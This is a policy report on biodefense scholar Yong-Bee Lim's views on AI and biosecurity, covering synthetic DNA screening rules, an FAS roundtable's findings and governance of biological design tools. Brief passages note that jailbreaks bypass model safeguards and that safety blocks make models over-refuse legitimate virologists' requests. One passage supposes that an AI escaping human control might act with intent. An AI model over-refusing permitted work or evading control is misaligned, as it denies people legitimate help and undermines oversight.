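# Yong-Bee Lim's policy recommendations on AI and biosecurity

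## Who Yong-Bee Lim is and what problem his proposals address

Yong-Bee Lim is a biodefense scholar who writes on AIxBio, the overlap between artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks, whether they come from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. Before he turned to AI, Lim studied amateur biologists and the oversight of risky pathogen research. He has worked at two US policy organizations, the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

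The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, on its page *AIxBio*, says AI could change how scientists develop medicines and vaccines and how fast they detect outbreaks, but warns that new models could make serious accidents or misuse more likely. Policymakers took up the subject only recently. In an April 2026 workshop summary, the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that it had gone from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. Lim was writing about AI's place in biology by December 2023.

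### Career

Lim earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at George Mason University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in biodefense there. According to the Center for Global Security Research, where he was a predoctoral intern, he worked with the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz on subjects ranging from Syrian chemical weapons to the spread of CRISPR gene editing in universities. In 2012 and 2013 he was an intern in the preparedness office of the US health department, which was then dealing with Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon attack. He also held research positions at two centers of the National Defense University, according to his Federation of American Scientists profile.

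His dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All* (2021), is about do-it-yourself biology, a movement of citizen scientists, artists and tinkerers who have experimented outside universities, government and industry since about 2008. George Mason University's *Biodefense Dissertations by Graduation Date* lists Koblentz as the dissertation's chair and dates it December 2020. Specialists in biological risk feared that the movement's disruptive ideology might harbor people who meant harm, that its members could now complete complex projects because they had the tools and protocols, and that anyone would eventually be able to obtain both. Lim found little or no evidence for these assumptions in the literature and set out to test them. He observed seven community laboratories in person before the pandemic stopped his travel, and interviewed 43 members across nine laboratories. People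 in the debate over AI have since made almost the same assumption that access to tools and protocols is enough to carry out complex biology.

At CSR, Lim was first a fellow and deputy director of the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons. He then became deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab and manager of CSR's biosecurity projects, according to the biography he supplied for the Milken Institute's *Yong-Bee Lim* page. On March 7, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) announced that he had joined as associate director of global risk, a post covering AI, nuclear weapons and space. He has since left, probably during 2026, since *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (FAS, 2026) still gave him that title in January. FAS now lists him as a former associate director. Its profile names no new employer but includes a visiting scholarship at Arizona State University,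 which he already held in 2023.

### Two ways AI may change biological risk

Most discussion of AIxBio risk starts by distinguishing two kinds of AI model. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are general-purpose and learn mainly from text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Sandbrink (2023) drew this distinction early, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, and linked each kind of model to a separate danger.

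The worry about language models is that they will give more people usable knowledge. A beginner who would otherwise need a trained colleague can ask a chatbot to explain a method, help plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed. Sandbrink argued that models such as GPT-4 could already supply information that might have let some historical weapons programs succeed.

Biological design tools matter more for experts, because they may extend what an expert can attempt. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that co-hosted the meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists report, points out that the same predictions can help a vaccine designer or show an attacker which parts of a virus let it evade immunity. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S.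 Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* takes the model Evo 2 as a sign that future tools could help develop new or enhanced pathogens and get them past existing safeguards.

The distinction between language models and biological design tools is less clear than it was in 2023, because developers are connecting language models with these tools and with automated laboratories. Lim makes little use of the distinction and does not assign a different danger to each kind of model. His paper in the FAS report gives as examples of rapid progress both AlphaFold and the scores of language models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on which they match or exceed PhD-level scientists.

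The help that AI gives a would-be attacker is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do in biology with an AI model than with other available resources. A chatbot that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Chaudhry reports a 2023–24 exercise, sponsored by the research organization RAND, in which people playing attackers planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Experts who judged the plans saw no statistically significant difference in quality. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift, which was also not statistically significant.

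Those results are poor guides to current systems. Twenty months after the GPT-4 test, OpenAI rated its o3 model a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and in May 2025 Anthropic added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the model's growing knowledge in the same area. By July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models provided "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". Having guidance is still some way from having a weapon, though, and the RAND exercise measured only the quality of plans.

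### From a digital design to a living organism

A model produces text or a sequence of letters. To turn that into a pathogen, someone has to obtain the biological material and a suitable laboratory, then grow the organism and scale up production without killing it or themselves. Chaudhry says most past attempts by non-state groups failed because these steps are difficult.

Much of the skill involved is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and struggle to write it down. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats*, instructions from a chatbot with its safeguards bypassed are unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon. The analysis also warns that the need for tacit skill may not remain a barrier, because AI-assisted training and laboratory automation could reduce it.

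Some other barriers have already fallen. Oliver Stephenson, Lim's colleague at FAS, estimates that synthetic DNA cost about $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the double strand) in 2000 and costs under 10 cents today, though he adds that the decline has largely leveled off. In 2017 researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for an estimated $100,000. They were trained scientists, so the case is stronger evidence that the materials are accessible than that the work now takes less skill. Lim describes cloud laboratories as automated facilities where a scientist can, to some extent, run whole experiments from a distant computer. If such services spread, a person could buy some of the skill that used to take years of lab work to acquire. Chaudhry notes that only some of these companies screen requests for dangerous experiments.

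The need for physical material also gives governments a place to intervene. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. President Biden's 2023 AI executive order, since revoked, called for a federal framework for such screening, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains.

Lim puts unusual weight on motive when he describes the problem. In his paper for FAS, he calls biology and AI "value-neutral tools" and writes that intent "is as key as capability". He argues that barriers to misuse vary with where people live and what they can obtain, but that someone must still want to do harm. So he asks analysts to track the technology's progress as well as changes in military doctrine, strategy and social norms that might make biological attack more or less acceptable. He also allows that an AI system that escaped human control might itself act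 with something like intent.

The same paper warns about hype, arguing that experts tend to predict the military effects of each new technology on speculative grounds, and that attention and money then rise and fall repeatedly. Lim wants work on disease surveillance and AI safety assessments to continue steadily throughout. This is sensible, and it fits a researcher whose dissertation tested whether fears about amateur biologists had any basis. It is less help to an official who has to decide what to restrict, because intent is much harder to observe than a model's test scores, and Lim offers no method for measuring it.

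### The written record

Lim's name appears on or near several kinds of document, and they are not equally good evidence of what he thinks.

| Date | Text | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All* | Lim |
| December 2023 | "Parsing the Great Gain of Function Debate" | Lim and Saskia Popescu |
| June 2025, published January 2026 | "Looking to the Future at the Bio x AI Risk Nexus", a paper in the Federation of American Scientists report | Lim |
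| January 2026 | Findings and policy options in the same report | FAS |

The paper on the "risk nexus" is the best direct evidence of Lim's views on AI. But he wrote it to prepare participants for a roundtable on June 12, 2025, so it is short, much of it surveys other people's opinions, and it ends with considerations more than proposals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where he was an editorial fellow in 2021, has also published his solo writing on biosecurity and disruptive technologies.

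Lim is committed to the conclusions of a text he co-signed, but outsiders cannot tell which author supplied which argument. The rest of the FAS report is even weaker evidence of his views. FAS thanks Lim for his contribution to the event and the report, but it attributes the findings to the participants and the policy options to itself. Quoting those options as Lim's recommendations would be a mistake, though he may well agree with them.

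CSR's institutional statements need the same care. They show the position of an organization where he held a senior post, and they count as his own only where he signed them. Some date from outside his time there. CSR endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) in December 2025, nine months after FAS announced his move, so the endorsement isn't evidence of his opinions. One of the better sources for his thinking during the CSR years is the 2023 article he wrote with Popescu, which he signed as a visiting scholar at Arizona State and not under CSR's name.

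### Oversight of risky research before AI

That article concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists add traits to an organism to learn how it works. The contested experiments give pathogens new or stronger properties, such as a greater ability to infect people. In November 2023 the US House of Representatives voted to ban the federal health department from funding work that could enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Lim and Popescu (2023) opposed the measure in *Defense Dossier*, a publication of the American Foreign Policy Council. Popescu is an epidemiologist at the University of Maryland.

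Their main recommendation was to extend oversight to all gain-of-function work, whoever funds it. They argued that US requirements covered only government-funded research while privately funded biology was growing, and that a funding ban would not close that gap. A ban also would not bind other countries, which might attract the researchers and companies that the United States drove away. They expected that within three to five years a ban would lead US scientists to avoid even permitted experiments out of caution, which would harm work on vaccines, diagnostics and drug-resistant microbes. They also argued that AI models for the life sciences need relevant research data, and that without findings from the contested experiments these models could be worse at predicting how viruses evolve or at finding treatments. Rival states that continued the research might then pull ahead.

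The case for closing the private-funding gap is stronger than the prediction of a chilling effect, because it follows from how the rules worked and holds whether or not one favors a ban. The predicted chilling effect has no figures to support it, and there is no estimate of how much an AI model would lose without the disputed data. The argument also does not address the risk that data that teaches a model to forecast dangerous changes in a virus might help someone design them. Chaudhry raises this concern in the 2026 FAS report, where he treats large collections of pathogen genomes as a possible hazard in AI training. Lim's emphasis had also changed by then. In 2023 he presented AI mainly as a benefit that a ban would endanger, but in the later paper he writes that AI and biology together could worsen existing biological weapons risks.

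The other two recommendations Lim made with Popescu reflect his preference for working with researchers. They proposed that laboratories borrow "just culture" from healthcare, a system in which staff can report errors and near-misses without punishment, though negligence still has consequences. They also wanted to test new forms of oversight before imposing them, using an approach modeled on "violet teaming", which Alexander Titus, a commissioner on the national commission on biotechnology, had proposed for AI. In violet teaming, people probe a system for weaknesses and design fixes while others are still building it. Lim and Popescu wanted pathogen researchers and security experts to do this together, repeatedly, throughout a project.

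Federal policy has since changed course. According to the Congressional Research Service, an executive order of May 5, 2025 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. The order also gave the office 90 days to do the same for the federal framework for screening synthetic DNA.

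## The 2023 AI executive order and the screening of synthetic DNA

The Biden administration created the screening framework that the May 2025 order directed the White House to rewrite. The framework was the first federal attempt to make screening more than voluntary, though companies had been checking orders by choice for years. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private groups began to think about misuse. By the mid-2000s, those groups had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use.

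The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued guidance on screening synthetic DNA in 2010. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, requires its members to follow a common screening protocol. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that these members make up roughly 80 percent of the industry. On October 13, 2023, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* set new baseline standards for companies, along with best practices for anyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA or RNA. A company outside the consortium could still ignore the guidance and the protocol without breaking any rule.

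### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 seventeen days later. Section 4.4 called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk and for a federal system for screening synthetic DNA.

Part of the assessment fell to the Department of Homeland Security. Pandora Report (2023), a biodefense newsletter, reproduces Senate testimony from that week by the department's secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas. He said that under the order, his Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was to help evaluate and reduce the danger that people would use AI to develop such weapons, including by misusing synthetic DNA. The office's legal authority was due to expire on December 21, and Mayorkas warned that the AI work would stop if Congress let that authority lapse.

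CSET pointed out that existing rules on dangerous research did not adequately define how much risk was too much, so it was unclear how experts would judge the risk that AI added. The order directed officials to consult AI experts and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not specify whether other life scientists would be consulted. When CSET reviewed progress under section 4.4, Matthew Walsh stressed that the studies had to produce something officials could act on, for example when deciding how much public access to the technology to allow.

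The screening provision was more concrete, giving agencies 180 days to draw up standards. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023) reported that compliance would be a condition of federal money for life science projects. The provision therefore put pressure on the buyers of synthetic DNA. Without a new law, a president has limited power to make private companies screen their customers, but can require laboratories that take federal grants to buy from companies that do.

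The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the resulting framework on April 29, 2024, almost exactly on schedule. It covered purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA and of benchtop synthesizers, which make them in the laboratory, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in its *Public Comment Response to RFI* that screening matters more as AI advances because synthesis is "a key bottleneck" between digital information and biological reality.

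### What Lim and his employers proposed

In December 2023, within about two months of the executive order, Lim and Saskia Popescu called on federal policymakers to close the gap in oversight of privately funded gain-of-function research. Of the recommendations that are certainly Lim's, this is the closest to the order's screening policy. It concerned experiments rather than DNA purchases, but the same reasoning applies because a screening rule that binds only federal grantees also leaves out privately funded researchers.

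CSR published "Supporting Follow-Up Screening for Flagged Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders" on May 7, 2024, eight days after the OSTP framework came out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the text under CSR's name, with no individual author. Lim probably knew the work because of his senior post at CSR, but that doesn't show that the recommendations are his.

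On April 9, 2024, eleven months before Lim joined, FAS and three other organizations advised the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which was preparing recommendations for Congress. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wanted the law to match the executive order's requirement for federally funded research and then go further, requiring every supplier and manufacturer to screen all customers and orders, and every purchaser to use a supplier that did so. They asked the commission to focus on two dangers: the return of pandemic viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories, and the creation of new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. They argued that a narrow focus on the worst cases would let the vast majority of work with AI and biotechnology proceed unobstructed.

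This principle for DNA orders is the same one Lim and Popescu had applied to pathogen research four months earlier. Lim would plausibly agree with the FAS letter, but he is not listed as an author.

### How the framework was replaced

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the screening framework remained. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that Executive Order 14292, of May 5, 2025, renewed the framework's link to federal funding. The order's 90-day deadline for a revised framework fell in early August. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the screening provisions but described other parts of the order as a threat to valuable research. It also asked the administration to give companies incentives to comply, so that American suppliers would stay competitive.

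The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, repeated the commitment. It called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that have robust sequence screening and customer verification, and for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation", a supplier's own word that it screens. The August deadline passed with no new framework.

Pressure for a law grew in the meantime. An open letter published on June 3, 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories came from the life sciences, technology, national security and past White House staffs, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from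 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organize the letter.

The AI executives' support is weak evidence that the burden is reasonable, since the rules would fall mainly on another industry. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence because the manufacturers would have to do the screening, although those that already screen would benefit if competitors had to bear the same costs.

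The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the basic design of 2024, in which recipients of federal life science funding may buy only from approved suppliers. The main change is who approves the suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the old framework. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now write the standards and verify the "screeners" that check sequences, while HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. NIST will also run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers.

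NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says violations of the policy can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The requirements will arrive in phases and take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Science*.

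### An ordinary order, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a blood test for a regulated livestock virus and orders the gene for one of the virus's proteins. The work is legitimate and fairly routine, but a screening system should still flag the order.

The supplier has to establish who the customer is by confirming that the researcher and the university are real and that the order plausibly belongs to the university's work. HHS also asks suppliers in its guidance to verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, including the end user, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. This check is the closest screening comes to assessing intent, which Lim considers as important as capability. It is indirect because a supplier that confirms where someone works still can't easily learn what that person means to do.

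The next step is to screen the sequence. The 2026 policy requires a NIST-verified screener to examine every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA or RNA. In the common "best match" method, software compares the order with a database of known sequences and finds the closest one. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes how the 2010 guidance applied this method. The software checked both the DNA and the proteins it could encode, and flagged an order when the best match was unique to an organism or toxin on a federal control list. Uniqueness matters because harmless and dangerous organisms share many genes, and flagging all of them would give reviewers too many orders to check. In the university's case, the protein belongs only to the regulated virus, so the software flags the order.

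A specialist then reviews the match and contacts the customer. CSR's May 2024 text is about this follow-up stage. The researcher explains the blood test, the university's biosafety officer confirms the project, and the supplier ships the gene. The supplier must keep its screening records and correspondence with the customer for at least eight years, so investigators can use them if a problem appears later.

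The supplier would have had to report the order if the explanation had not satisfied it. The new policy adds a second reporting channel. According to NTI, the screeners themselves will pass flagged orders to the FBI or other federal agencies. The university's harmless purchase could therefore be recorded in a government file. NIST still has to standardize the procedures and timelines for reporting. If most reports concern legitimate virologists, the agencies will need a quick way to tell which ones deserve attention.

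### What the rules cost and what they miss

Suppliers can object that screening costs money. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds that the software is generally fairly cheap and that the larger expense is skilled people to review ambiguous orders. It adds that newer tools, including AI, can reduce the need for that review, and that many companies already find screening affordable enough to do voluntarily. A uniform rule would also remove the price advantage of suppliers that skip screening.

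The burden on public institutions looks like the more serious problem. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to give biosafety officers much more work. Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money to do such a large job in a short time. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without enough people to check suppliers' claims, the system would drift back toward accepting those claims on trust.

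Benchtop machines pose a different problem because no outside company sees what their owners make. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. The 2026 policy also requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography can make secure, centralized screening possible even for machines with no network connection.

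The policy covers new equipment, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them. IFP also wants a standard process for screening the chemicals that the machines use, which might eventually cover some of the older ones, since they need these chemicals too.

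Gronvall also complains that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, replies that the US market could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also pursuing their own initiatives. Lim and Popescu, by contrast, had predicted that a US ban on funding gain-of-function research would push scientists and companies abroad. Both arguments can be right, because a ban gives people a reason to leave, whereas screening is a condition of selling in a market that most suppliers want to be in. That condition does not affect companies that never sell to Americans, however.

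Lists of known threats may also fall behind sequences designed with AI, though Francesco Aprile of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that targeted changes to existing software significantly improve detection. CSIS proposes a standardized, AI-enabled screening system.

Even perfect screening of synthetic DNA would leave other routes open, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more investment in vaccines and hospital readiness. Lim's call for steady work on disease surveillance rests on a similar view, since surveillance helps whatever the source of an outbreak.

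### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

The largest gap is still the one that Lim and Popescu identified in research oversight. A private company, an individual or a laboratory with no federal money can buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy asks agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for doing this. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone. This seems likely for suppliers with many university customers, but much less likely for suppliers that sell only to private buyers, because those suppliers have little reason to take on the cost.

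Closing the gap requires a law. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, set up audits and adversarial tests, and order a review of the government's scattered biosecurity powers. It appears to be the bill NTI cites as S. 3741. A House bill on DNA synthesis security, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it with the Energy and Commerce Committee.

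Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into a single bill that the next Congress could enact early in its term. Under NTI's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules for all suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, and would review those rules every two years.

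The federal government has not applied to DNA orders the principle that Lim and Popescu proposed for pathogen research. The 2026 policy tightens the obligation for buyers who were already covered but does not extend it to anyone else. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would come much closer to what Lim and Popescu wanted.

Their other ideas were meant for laboratories, so the comparison with screening is loose. NIST's plan to probe screeners for weaknesses somewhat resembles the testing they recommended. The policy's penalties, however, conflict with the "just culture" of blame-free error reporting that they favored. One researcher's violation can count against an entire university, which gives administrators a strong motive to train their staff but may also make someone who accidentally bought from the wrong supplier less willing to report it.

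## Cooperation with AI developers and norms for biological AI tools

A DNA supplier learns of a project only when someone orders material. The company whose AI model helped plan the project may have seen signs of it much earlier, and also decides who can test the model before release. Any policy on AI and biosecurity must therefore specify what AI developers share, with whom, and whether sharing is voluntary.

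Lim appears to have signed no proposal on this question while at CSR. The closest is the "violet teaming" he and Popescu recommended in 2023, in which researchers and security experts would share what they knew about a project's weaknesses before any rule required it. Lim and Popescu did not extend this arrangement to companies building AI models, though it would be easy to do so.

### Lim's paper for the 2025 roundtable

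Lim's paper in the Federation of American Scientists report is mostly about how people argue over biology and AI. He says technical progress drives the risk, but expert debate and public framing also influence it.

Lim starts with disagreement among experts. One scheme he cites sorts AI dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI, but nobody has settled how likely each one is. Biosecurity specialists are also divided, with some thinking biological weapons are inevitable and others seeing major barriers to developing them. The word "biosecurity" used to mean keeping dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge in authorized hands, but it now increasingly includes public health. Officials who agree to "strengthen biosecurity" could therefore have different measures in mind, such as locks or vaccines.

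Lim then describes the stories that governments and the public tell about AI and biology. Drawing on an analysis from CSET, he lists four about AI: an international arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. People describe biology as an existential danger, a green technology or an engine of growth, and he thinks the COVID-19 pandemic has polarized that debate. He doesn't trace how each story affects policy, but some effects are easy to guess. An official who sees an arms race with China will hesitate to share testing methods abroad, and one who sees a gold rush will resist anything that delays a product.

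Lim ends the paper by calling cooperation "the key" to safety from global catastrophic risks. He does not say which companies or agencies should cooperate, what they should exchange or whether the law should require them to. He mentions military and societal norms but does not propose a code of conduct for people who build biological AI tools.

### What the roundtable found

More than 50 experts from universities, companies and government attended the roundtable in Washington. Staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan were there, as were officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. FAS drew three findings from the discussion.

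AI gives more people access to biological knowledge and extends what experts can attempt. Participants said many existing frameworks assume that only a few well-resourced institutions have dangerous capabilities. If that assumption fails, governments will have to deal with more kinds of people and places, including some without federal funding, which is the gap Lim and Popescu had raised.

The second finding concerns evidence. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The delay is worse in biology because results vary with local conditions and a plausible written answer may fail in the lab. Studies of a single model can also miss what a user achieves by combining several models and automated tools. Participants wanted tests that resemble real use and keep pace with new releases. Several suggested publishing the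 general results and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels, which is the report's clearest account of what developers and officials would exchange.

The third finding is that governments can reduce the risk now, despite the uncertainty, by using several layers of defense. Developers can restrict what models do, DNA companies can check orders, and health authorities can prepare to detect and contain an outbreak. Participants thought the most practical measures currently lay outside the models. The report also cautions that natural microbes often triggered false alarms in BioWatch, the US program for detecting the release of biological agents in cities, which undermined trust in the system.

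The second finding matters most for relations with developers, because officials who cannot measure a model's effect have little basis for demanding changes to it. However, the report rarely gives the number of participants who held a view, and "several attendees" could mean three people or twenty. The findings are therefore better read as themes of a discussion than as a consensus of the field.

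### Five options for discussion

After the findings, FAS listed five policy options "for discussion purposes" and said that including them did not imply that any participant endorsed them.

| Option | Who would act | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid evaluation | US government | A standing program would test repeatedly how much uplift AI gives, with biologists involved |
| Research agenda | Congress | Funding would go to cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies of uplift |
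| Wider synthesis screening | US government | More suppliers would adopt best practices and have clear ways to report concerns |
| Risk-tiered managed access | Model developers | Users would get different levels of access, and developers would monitor use |
| Less fragmented governance | Executive branch | Agencies would coordinate their responsibilities and give industry clearer guidance |

The first two options depend on each other, because a testing program needs sound measures and a research agenda would supply them. FAS does not propose requiring developers to hand over their models, so the program would presumably rely on their goodwill. It would also need an agreed threshold for acting on results. In his own paper for the roundtable, Chaudhry asks where AI help becomes significant but does not answer. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues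 that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. The FAS options include no such triggers, so an agency could measure a worrying increase in uplift and have no agreed response.

Of the options, managed access requires the most from developers. Under this system, a student who asks a chatbot how vaccines work might not need any check. A virologist who wants help growing a virus might first have to show that she works at a recognized laboratory. The developer might limit help with changing how a virus spreads to a few approved projects, or refuse it to everyone. The developer would also keep logs and look for unusual patterns of use.

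A developer has already limited access to a model because of its capabilities, though the concern was cybersecurity rather than biology. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Companies will therefore sometimes hold back a commercial product voluntarily, but they can later change their minds, and their competitors need not follow.

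Managed access depends on how well the developer knows its users. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is weak evidence of hostile purpose, since people also do it for privacy or to get around regional restrictions, but combined with the subject of the requests, it gives investigators a starting point. Unlike capability tests, which measure only what a model can do, logs of this kind record what people tried to do, so they partly address Lim's problem of observing intent.

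In his paper for the roundtable, Stephenson warns that blocking harmful answers can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, and that users can easily bypass many safeguards by "jailbreaking", or wording a request to get past them. Excessive refusals may hurt legitimate virologists most, because their ordinary questions look the most suspicious.

The option on fragmentation responds to confusion over how to classify biological AI tools. Chaudhry asks whether an AI that can design DNA should count as a munition under export controls, a software product or a public health matter, and each answer would put a different agency in charge.

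The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) went further later in 2026 with *Converging Risks*, a follow-up report on AI's effects on biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. *Converging Risks* calls for trusted channels between agencies and AI developers, and for enough government expertise to judge claims about AI "without relying entirely on private-sector assurances". That expertise would correct a weakness in the earlier options, since an agency that can't check a company's claims has to take its word for them. The follow-up is also an FAS position, and its summary does not mention Lim.

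### Why biological design tools need different measures

Most of these ideas suit a company that runs a language model on its own servers. Such a company can refuse a request, suspend an account or quickly add a safeguard. But biological design tools often come from academic groups that release them openly, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run a copy privately, and the developer can't cut off their access or see what they do with it.

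Evo 2 was developed by the Arc Institute, a US research organization, not one of the large AI companies. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says that scientists used the model to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses and found that quite a lot of them were viable. The viruses do not infect people, and skilled scientists did the laboratory work. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence of what design tools can do than a benchmark score, because the designs worked outside the computer.

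Moulange, Tessa Alexanian of CSR and three other co-authors considered the policy problem in a 2023 paper, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*. They argue that rules written for language models may work less well for design tools, which need less computing power to train and are often open source. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could miss a small but capable biological model. They propose measures on risk assessment, transparency, access and cybersecurity, among other things, and expect developers and governments to coordinate closely.

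Research groups can best limit misuse of an openly released tool before its release. They can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, ask outside experts to test the model, or keep the weights private and offer access through a website. The last option lets a group manage access but makes it harder for other scientists to inspect or adapt the tool. It also requires the group to vet users, and a small laboratory probably lacks the staff and money to do that. NTI expects design tools to help with new treatments, agriculture and materials science, so restricting all of them would hinder that work. A sensible policy would focus on the few tools that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and would fund the vetting of users.

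The December 2025 recommendations from INHR are broader and less specific, covering both general-purpose and biological models. INHR asks governments to invest in education and training, so that government, industry and universities have people who understand AIxBio risks, and to work with AI developers and biosecurity experts on safe innovation. The education and training would help with the shortage of people who know both fields, which Stephenson counts among the basic obstacles. The paper by Moulange, Alexanian and their colleagues would be more useful to an official drafting rules for design tools.

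Besides CSR and Johns Hopkins, endorsers of the INHR text include Tianjin University's biosafety center, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and St Petersburg State University. Participants at the FAS roundtable had hoped that scientific meetings and unofficial talks could establish norms while formal diplomacy moved slowly, and the endorsements suggest this is possible. More than 100 experts also met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons, according to Herzog and colleagues. None of these groups can bind a government, and broad wording makes it easier to get signatures from rival countries.

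Lim is not an author of the design tools paper or the INHR recommendations, so neither adds to the record of his own proposals.

### How strong is the case for acting now?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the best direct test of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. In this randomized trial of 153 novices, help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial tested laboratory work, while the RAND exercise tested written plans.

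The trial can't settle the question for today's systems, because developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, because it tested novices. Biologists may gain more because they can already carry out the advice. And a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there was no effect.

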